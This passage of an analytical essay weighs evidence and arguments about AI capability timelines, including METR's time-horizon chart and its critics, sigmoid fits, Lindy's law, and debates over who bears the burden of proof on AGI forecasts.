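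Wyeth also argued that the chart combines two technologies. In this account, models trained mainly to predict text had stalled at time horizons of a few minutes in 2023, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produced the growth after that. One reader replied that Wyeth's example of the older kind, GPT-4o, was unusually weak. Its time horizon was nine minutes, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18 and 28. Wyeth still thought the reasoning models were improving faster. If so, the chart is another case of Gwern's stacked sigmoids.

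In 2026 Wyeth added a note to the top of the post: "It looks like I was wrong!" Wyeth had written in 2025 that it would be a reason to reconsider if METR's results held up, and they did. The small number of data points turned out to be a poor reason to expect the growth to fade. The post's larger question, whether AGI will arrive before 2030, is still open.

### Whose hours are on the axis?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) is a more thorough attack and concludes that the chart "cannot be saved". Some of the criticism concerns the tasks. A computer scores them all, the AI works alone, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work differs in these ways, and they also rated the tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been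 the headline result.

That is a good reason not to read a one-hour horizon as the ability to do an hour of anybody's job. METR has since found, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), that the figure depends heavily on the kind of work. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system was improving more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

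Witkin also suspected that models had seen some of the answers. Of the 35 task groups Witkin could identify in the main part of the suite, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public instructions. METR (2026) checked this in a March note by recalculating horizons without any public tasks. Most changed by only 5% to 10%, and some went up, so leaked answers don't explain the results for most models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

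The human times are a bigger problem. METR's staff found most of the engineers through their professional contacts, and the main part of the original suite had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid people by the hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but Witkin argues that the average participant could still earn more by going slowly. METR reports that on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, the staff who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than outside engineers.

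Defenders of the chart answer that this doesn't affect the growth rate. Suppose that every human time is too long by a factor $k$. The corrected horizon is $h/k$, and

$$\log (h/k) = \log h - \log k.$$

The whole line moves down by the same amount and keeps its slope.

Witkin replies that the errors won't all be the same size. An expert can't save much time on a ten-second task, but might cut a ten-hour task to one hour. In that case the chart exaggerates the growth rate. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. If the error grew steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to tenfold on the longest, the true span would be a factor of 1,000, or three powers of ten instead of four. A doubling time of seven months would then become $7 \times 4/3$, or about 9.3 months. That would be a serious correction, though growth would still be exponential.

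*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November to include much of the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The reanalysis allowed for tasks that few people had attempted, for failed attempts, and for tasks where METR had only an estimate of the human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

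The horizons were less stable. If METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than the typical person by as much as individuals usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone fails after three hours probably takes longer than that to complete. Witkin's correction lowers them.

Witkin had also predicted that proper error bars on the human times would be enormous. In the reanalysis, including this uncertainty widened the error bars on the horizons by only 14%. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had taken on the harder tasks. If they did, METR has underestimated how long hard tasks take a typical person, and AI's horizons have doubled faster than the chart shows. The data also contain too few specialists to fully settle Witkin's worry that specialists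 would do the long tasks much faster.

It helps to convert these doubts into time. An error by a factor $k$ delays any milestone by $\log_2 k$ doublings:

| Change to the measure | Factor | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human times too long by the spread between people | 2.3 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
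| Speed of the code's maintainers instead of outsiders | 5 to 18 | 16 to 29 months | 8 to 15 months |
| Operating a computer by sight instead of software tasks | 40 to 100 | 37 to 47 months | 19 to 24 months |

Most of these delays are shorter than the two-year gap between the seven-month and 3.6-month lines. Witkin is right that the numbers on the axis are unreliable, which matters for judging what a model can do today. But the chart's growth rate has held up under most of the corrections critics have proposed, so the claim that the chart reveals "almost nothing" goes too far.

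### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

In August, Gregory Lewis (2026) raised an objection in *General capability* that accurate human times wouldn't answer. Lewis argues that AI capability has no unit that, like a degree Celsius, always means the same amount, so nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

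The time horizon has a consistent unit, but that unit is human time, and the trendline argument is about the ability of machines. Going from three minutes to 30 covers the same distance on METR's chart as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases, but the two may require very different amounts of improvement in the AI.

Nguyen and Fithian were able to test this, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that logarithm with a flexible function $f$, the same for every model, and let the data determine its shape:

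$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function $f$ was close to a straight line over most of the range. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

A model's horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Between the horizons of GPT-4 (about four minutes) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18 minutes, later 28), difficulty barely rises with task length, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The models that came between these two therefore needed less improvement to climb the chart than its even spacing suggests.

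Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's published error bars.

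They also found that repeated attempts at a task provide less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, with the success probability given by METR's curve, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less evidence than eight independent observations would, so the chart depends even more on how many different tasks METR has.

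None of this challenges the exponential growth, and Nguyen and Fithian say so. One of their results supports it. When they plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled points were almost identical to METR's. So ability on these tasks has risen steadily too, and the flat stretch mostly affects the label in hours. But people are persuaded by that label, because "a month of human work" sounds like a level that would amount to AGI, and no ability score obviously does.

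The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so projecting a longer horizon means extrapolating how difficulty rises with task length, as well as how AI improves over time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with length in the same way. If difficulty stays flat between 30 and 167 hours, AI could reach a month-long horizon (167 working hours) soon and with little real improvement. If it rises steeply, reaching that horizon could take much longer, even if AI kept improving at its present rate.

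### How METR reads its own chart

METR is more cautious than many of the people who share the chart. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), written in January 2026 by one of the original paper's main authors, says that people exaggerate the precision of the estimates and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

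The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long those take a person.

METR's March note shows how much the estimate depends on the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures had made the curve slope gently, and a gentle slope also implies more success on very long tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger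 source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

Noise in the human times probably also inflates the horizons at the top of the chart. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. One correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

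The January note also warns against treating the horizon as a measure of how much work people can hand over. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending METR's curve to that level, with the value of $\beta$ used above, gives a horizon about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 40 seconds for a model whose 50% horizon is one hour. The exact figure is unreliable because the curve fits badly at high success rates, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Even so, the tasks a model can do dependably are much shorter than its 50% horizon.

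Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if the AI needs help half as often, METR expects its failures to be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to fix. Estimating how much AI speeds up research would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.

Very long horizons are also hard to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project with ordinary supervision from a manager, or that it can do the job with no supervision. METR has no tasks that would distinguish between the two. According to the January note, there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AGI's horizon would have no upper limit,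 but there is little data on how sharply the line would bend.

METR stands by the graph's slope. According to the January note, the paper's most important results were a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, and the paper had done well on both. Since then, the horizon has grown much faster than that extrapolation. The note had already given one reason for caution about such an acceleration. METR has no human completion times for most of its longer tasks, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths would distort recent growth much more than growth since 2019.

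The November update used longer tasks and some whose results are hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested when the tasks involved coding and optimisation, but did less well when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

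Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier and now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the models' weaker results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmarks and everyday research is very large.

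A computer can check every task in METR's main suite, but only some of an AI researcher's work. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Anyone who extends METR's line to a fully automated researcher therefore assumes that AI's judgment will improve as fast as its coding, and the line provides almost no evidence about whether it will.

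## The Wharton sigmoid, Scott Alexander's reply and the burden of proof

On a logarithmic chart, growth that will soon level off can look just like growth that won't. In February 2026 a team from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School argued that METR's data fit the first kind at least as well as the second. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid to them:

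$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2).$$

Here $d$ is a model's release date, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The horizon's monthly gain in minutes rises until the curve's inflection point and then falls. METR's original paper had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on their paper.

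That date implies a low ceiling, because a sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve passes close to that figure and was lower at the June inflection point, so it should level off at roughly four and a half hours at most.

### Minutes or logarithms

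The sigmoid seems to fit far better than METR's line. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. (If the unit is minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes.) But they warn that the comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself, and then kept score with the same error. METR minimized the squared error in the horizon's *logarithm*. This choice determines which models matter, as two hypothetical misses show:

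| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% too high for GPT-4 (horizon 4 minutes) | 4 | 0.164 |
| 10% too high for GPT-5 (horizon 137 minutes) | 188 | 0.009 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small miss on GPT-5 counts 47 times as much as the large miss on GPT-4, but in logarithms it counts only about one-eighteenth as much. Because the sigmoid was fitted in minutes, it mostly follows the newest few models, and large percentage errors on the older ones barely affect its score.

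Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why growth might level off. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big).$$

Base ability, $b$, comes from larger networks and better data, while reasoning ability, $r$, applies only to reasoning models. Both are sigmoids. On this account, base ability grew quickly until further scaling became too expensive, and then reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept combined ability rising. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

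The paper proves a theorem about a simplified version, in which $k$ sigmoids multiply together and reach their inflection points one after another, at intervals of $\alpha$. The product grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, then hardly at all. The growth rate shows why:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big).$$

Each term is close to 1 while its technology is young and close to 0 once it has matured, so the growth rate is roughly the number of technologies that still have room to improve. This is a precise version of Gwern's stacked sigmoids. Growth from a fixed set of technologies can only slow down, so a steady trend requires somebody to keep adding new ones.

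Readers can learn little from the paper's error scores. When Ge and colleagues made $b$ and $r$ exponentials instead of sigmoids, the error rose to 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve. Yet setting $\gamma_2$ close to zero turns this version into METR's curve, so it could have matched METR's score almost exactly. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. They also scored every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's.

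Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", not to make their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has the same aim but a much firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

METR rejects sigmoid fits because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The arithmetic supports the second point. Since $\sigma(u) = e^u/(1+e^u)$,

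$$\frac{\sigma(u)}{e^u} = 1 - \sigma(u).$$

A sigmoid that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is therefore only 10% below the exponential it started as. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two, and a sigmoid doesn't fall that far behind until its inflection point. But the difficulty of telling the two curves apart helps Ge and colleagues as much as METR. Points measured up to a tenth of the ceiling would still look straight, yet an exponential would reach the ceiling from there in only 3.3 more doublings, which is less than two years at seven months each.

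### What later models did to the curve

There was some evidence against the single sigmoid before the paper came out. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes. This was slightly above the curve's ceiling, but the error bars were wide enough to leave room for a plateau. On 20 February, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Even the low end of its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

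The two-part model did less badly because its plateau came later. But until July 2026 it matched METR's line, which doubles every seven months and reaches only about five hours by then. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

These results refute the June 2025 inflection point but, if anything, support the claim that such forecasts are fragile, because METR's own seven-month line was too low by a factor of about four. A better way to compare curves is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which one predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this in April 2026 for four measures, including METR's horizon. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. So Ge and colleagues seem to have correctly identified what was driving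 the growth but misjudged when it would fade.

### Lindy's law as a default

People often respond to a rising chart by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Scott Alexander answered them in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that growth must flatten at some point, but replies that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". He gives the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", ahead of the solar projections. That is a bit unfair, since the paper disclaims forecasting, but its claim that the inflection point has already passed invites the criticism.

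Alexander then asks how long a trend should last. The best way to find out is to understand what drives it. Forecasters can predict when an epidemic will peak, for example, if they know how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many can still catch it. AI forecasters know what data centres cost and how long they take to build. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody really knows why scaling laws hold. For anyone who regards the whole process as a mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has.

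The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend is $a$ years old and will last $T$ years in total. If now is a random moment in its life, then the fraction $a/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives another $s$ years only if $a/T$ is below $a/(a+s)$, so

$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{a}{a+s}.$$

Alexander dates the start of the current AI era to 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then $1 - 7/9$, or 22%.

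Even if one accepts the rule, the 22% figure depends on whether "average" means the median or the mean. The essay says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted. Under the formula above, seven more years is the median, while the mean is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. In the Pareto distributions that Alexander uses, the chance of surviving another $s$ years is $(a/(a+s))^q$, and the 22% comes from setting $q$ to 1. For the mean remaining life to be seven years, $q$ has to be 2. The chance of the trend ending within two years is then $1-(7/9)^2$, or 40%.

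The starting date matters more:

| What counts as the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modern deep learning, since 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Scaling, since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, since September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% |

Alexander writes that the relevant age of a mysterious trend is the time since it last changed shape. By that rule there is a strong case for the last row, because the slope changed when reasoning models arrived. An advocate could reply that this change was an acceleration, whereas doubters are waiting for a slowdown, so the trend's age should still be counted from 2019. That is a fair reply, but it gives up the claim that the growth rate is constant. If the trend is only "fast growth of some kind", Lindy's law can suggest that fast growth will continue, but not when it will reach a particular level.

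It is also doubtful that now is a random moment. Alexander's illustration is a walker who happens upon a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. The walker's arrival has nothing to do with the geyser. But people write essays about a trend once it has become impressive, and hardly anybody was asking in 2019 how long language models would keep improving. If trends attract attention mostly when they are well advanced, they will tend to have less time left than Lindy's law suggests. In 1965 the air speed record had been rising for 59 years, so the law would have given it a 3% chance of stalling within two years, and it has risen by only 6% since. (One such failure doesn't refute the rule. A forecaster who says 3% should be wrong 3% of the time.)

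Lindy's law can also be used to argue against imminent AGI. In the 70 years since the field of AI began, no machine has been able to do the full range of human intellectual work. If that absence is treated as the process of unknown lifespan, the law gives a 3% chance of AGI within two years and a median wait of another 70. An advocate will correctly object that this leaves out everything people have learned about AI since 1956, but the 22% leaves out just as much, including the limits on spending that lead Aschenbrenner to expect a slowdown. The result depends mostly on which process the law is applied to.

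The choice of start date matters less over short periods. Going from a 27-hour horizon to a working month takes about 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at METR's latest rate. As of November 2026, the chance of the trend ending within that time was 9% if it began in 2019 and 26% if it began in September 2024. Either way, the default favours METR's measure reaching a working month.

### Who has to prove what

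Alexander ends by placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI's capabilities "will never reach some particular scary level." He says that if they have a model of AI progress, they should present it, with figures for things like data centre growth, and explain where existing models go wrong, and that if they don't, they should explain why they aren't using Lindy's law.

This is reasonable for the people the essay describes, because "never" is a strong claim and merely pointing out that exponentials end doesn't support it. But most doubters in the timelines dispute take a weaker position. They think AGI probably won't arrive by 2027 or 2030, or they don't find the case for those dates convincing. People who are only unconvinced haven't made a forecast that they need to defend.

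Philosophers of argument have studied this problem, mostly with courts and everyday disputes in mind. An *argument from ignorance* concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or the reverse. Textbooks used to treat it simply as a fallacy, but Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) that it is often reasonable. Its strength depends on how thoroughly people have searched for evidence and whether a search would have found it if it existed. A timetable that shows no stop at a town is good evidence that the train doesn't stop there, since railways list their stops.

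Step 2 of the trendline argument is that nothing known will stop the rise before the date in question. To infer from this that nothing will stop it is an argument from ignorance. By Walton's test, the inference is fairly strong for obstacles such as shortages of chips and electricity, because many well-paid people look for them, and a shortage that will slow the rise within two years would probably be visible in order books today. The inference is weak if the obstacle is a missing idea. If AGI requires a learning method nobody has thought of, nobody would be able to see that it was missing, so the lack of reports about it is little evidence that AGI doesn't require one.

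Walton also wrote about *presumptions*, which are claims that people accept provisionally, without proof, so that they can get on with a discussion or a decision. A presumption stands until someone produces evidence against it. The forecast that a measure of AI will keep rising for another year or two seems to deserve that status. Trend forecasts for technology have a decent record at that range, and METR's trend has continued despite several predictions that it would slow down. Anyone who says that the horizon will stop growing next year ought to give a reason.

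The presumption does not extend to AGI. Suppose that a trend has a 78% chance of continuing for two more years, as Alexander calculates, and that it would then reach some level $L$. If AI can become AGI only by this route, then

$$P(\text{AGI}) = 0.78 \times P(L \text{ amounts to AGI}).$$

Someone who thinks that $L$ has a 60% chance of amounting to AGI should put AGI at 47%, and someone who says 10% should put it at 8%, even though both accept Alexander's default in full. Neither can claim a presumption for their 60% or 10%, because no measure of AI has ever reached a level that everyone agreed was AGI, so there is no record of past cases to support one. An advocate has a point in saying that the trend will continue unless critics can show otherwise, but saying the same about the arrival of AGI extends that presumption to step 4 without justification.

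### Thorstad's burden on the other side

The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict fast growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he considers the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that such growth is possible, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough.

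Thorstad has four further reasons for doubt. The first is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, after adjusting for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The second is that bottlenecks limit overall progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. The third is physical limits, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

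Thorstad warns against extrapolation with the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model implied that at this accelerating pace the population would become infinite by 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion. The example casts some doubt on Alexander's 22%, though Thorstad, like Alexander, chose his example knowing how the trend had turned out.

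The claim about linear gains is the weakest of the four. A year after Thorstad invited opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had done so, METR provided one. Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the units. Elo ratings are already logarithmic, because every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 200 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, multiplying by about 3.2 each year. Lewis makes the same complaint about two popular charts of AI progress. Epoch AI's index of capabilities rises in a nearly straight line and METR's time horizons curve upward, but Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same thing.

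Thorstad and Alexander mostly discuss different forecasts, so they disagree less than they seem to about who has to prove what. Alexander defends the forecast that a measured trend will continue for a few more years. Thorstad disputes the forecast that growth will continue until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and writes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". It's consistent to think that METR's trend line will probably hold through 2027 and that the forecast Thorstad disputes needs far more evidence than that line provides. AGI by 2027 falls somewhere between the two forecasts, and how much evidence it needs depends on how far today's models are from AGI, which is the subject of step 4.

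### The unstated premise

In 2025, the researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to find out exactly where they disagreed about that distance. Demski gave AGI roughly a 50% to 60% chance of arriving within about five years. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen wanted to know how anyone could be so confident. He had asked many people and felt that they always left out a step. He reconstructed their argument as saying that AI systems keep learning to do new tasks, and that although they may do worse on truly novel ones, current research will soon fix that, because the list of tasks they can do has kept growing.

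Benson-Tilsen called this an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, and suggested several candidates for the missing premise. One was that the tasks AI can do have been getting more creative and will continue to. He asked what justified that induction. Another was that AI needn't be creative, so long as it does enough of the drudgery for human researchers to reach AGI quickly. A third was that current AI is already fully creative.

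Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the training data come from humans, so a stop at that level would not be a coincidence. Demski agreed that this invalidated the argument as stated, and turned to training methods. A model that only imitates text can't do better than the people who wrote it. One trained on human ratings can improve as long as people can tell better answers from worse. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises the limit again, to whatever a test can detect. Developers had made two such changes of method within a few years, and Demski expected them to find others.

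When pressed for his underlying reasons, Demski gave a version of the trendline argument: "so far, new sigmoids keep happening". He compared the situation to two people watching water rise against a dam, one worried because the water is now several feet high and the other repeating that the top of the dam is very far up. He was cautious about how much this established. When he looked at Aschenbrenner's chart, he asked how anyone had decided where to put the labels, and he called the line-go-up view neither obviously persuasive nor obviously wrong.

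The dam analogy fits the dispute because the trendline measures the height of the water but not the height of the dam. Demski noted that people even disagreed about how to measure the water. To estimate the height of the dam, Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas, that a computer doesn't contain them by default, and that there isn't strong evidence that researchers have most of them. He concludes that people should be fairly uncertain, which spreads the probability over a long time. Demski replied that the same reasoning would have shown that bridges were a long way off, even though people were trying to build them.

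Benson-Tilsen also has a burden of proof, because he put the chance that the big AI companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. Laplace's rule, applied only to the age of the field, gives about 7% for any five-year period around now. A lower estimate requires evidence beyond the field's age. But he said he would have found an estimate of 15% much less strange than Demski's 60%, so his main complaint was about Demski's confidence.

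His most useful idea is what he calls the "missing update". When a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they thought. Someone might reasonably have expected a machine that could hold a fluent conversation to be close to AGI, but when such machines appeared, they weren't. Demski accepted this and admitted to having expected more "actual understanding" to come with that level of fluency. When a model does a task that a skeptic had named as proof of real intelligence, the skeptic was wrong about the model, the task or both. This weakens the argument that AGI is imminent because skeptics have been proved wrong.

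Demski worried that failing to update can become a habit of defining real intelligence as whatever AI can't yet do, and asked for a concrete prediction, such as an analogy test that future models would fail. This is a fair request to make of a doubter, and much easier to meet than a demand to disprove AGI.

### A skeptic with a mechanism

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides the kind of model Alexander demands. It argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience and that AI learns very slowly, so it puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand.

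The main evidence is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league in the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games, then by playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post uses a generous estimate of the practice a human professional needs, 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. That comes to 23 years of play, so the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. The post argues that more data and computing power can't make up the difference. For many skills, such as psychotherapy or closed-door negotiation, there is hardly any data. Other skills require people to adapt to changes that don't appear in any past data. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

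This is a better objection than the remark about sigmoids because it identifies a cause and makes testable claims. According to the post, language models had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, and even a millionfold increase in data and computing power probably wouldn't change this. That claim soon failed, when AI systems proved long-standing open conjectures in mathematics in 2026. Another prediction in the post was that the exhaustion of scaling would become increasingly apparent, but in the following year METR's longest measured horizon rose from under five hours to as many as 27. Ord's figure may well be right for the methods it covers, but it limits progress only if developers keep using computing power as inefficiently as before.

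The argument from AlphaStar to a one-in-a-thousand forecast is also incomplete. The post says that data efficiency has been improving, but not nearly fast enough, and gives no rate. The gap is a factor of 2,600, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. If data efficiency improved by half an order of magnitude a year, the rate Aschenbrenner uses for efficiency in computing power, the gap would close in a little under seven years, around September 2032, just inside the deadline. Nobody has shown that data efficiency improves that fast, and it may improve much more slowly, but justifying a forecast of under 0.1% takes something close to proof that it can't improve that fast.

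Demski argued that language models' inefficient learning isn't built into the technology, citing the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Entrants matched GPT-2 by adjusting the network's design and training on the same text more times. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than a human, so the models were still learning far less than a person does from the same amount of language. Both are right, and the result is evidence that the gap can shrink but doesn't show that it will close soon.

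The argument is strongest for work where experience is scarce and feedback is slow, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America gives this as an example of work where reinforcement learning is harder to apply. If automating AI research depends on such choices, poor data efficiency could delay it even while the measured horizons keep growing.

The post's extreme confidence comes instead from an argument from ignorance. It says that accounts of near-term AGI have met objections with "no good answers", and concludes that those accounts are impossible. This argument is weak by Walton's test, since a forum discussion is not a thorough search. The post also names an ability that AGI needs and models lack, learning from video as they now learn from text, and says "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a necessary problem will be solved can't be 99.9% sure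 that it won't be solved within seven years.

According to both Benson-Tilsen and the Forum post, AGI will need new ideas. In a companion essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that this needn't mean a long wait. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. By Lindy's law, the chance of an equally revolutionary idea reaches 25% at $s = a/3$, or three years. For an idea as big as modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, it takes a little over five. Alexander adds that the new method could catch up quickly, because the computing power to scale it would already exist. Developers also have little reason to look for a replacement while the current method still works. If it stopped working, Alexander expects that they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, then resume scaling where they had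 left off.

Reasoning models are a partial example of this. OpenAI had already released o1-preview when news organisations reported trouble with ordinary pretraining in late 2024, so developers had a new method to scale almost at once. But this is only one example. A 25% chance of a revolutionary idea also isn't a 25% chance of AGI. Alexander lists six landmark discoveries on the road to modern language models, beginning with neural networks in the 1950s, and each led to something short of AGI. If AGI requires two more discoveries of that size, the wait will be longer than if it requires one.

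Ge and colleagues ended on nearly the same question. In their model, growth continues only if someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they left it to others to judge whether that will happen. In May 2026, Lindy's law, counting from September 2024, gave a 54% chance that the growth from reasoning models would end within two years, and the same chance that an equally large breakthrough would arrive in that time. If the two events are independent, the chance that the new breakthrough arrives before the current growth ends is exactly one half.

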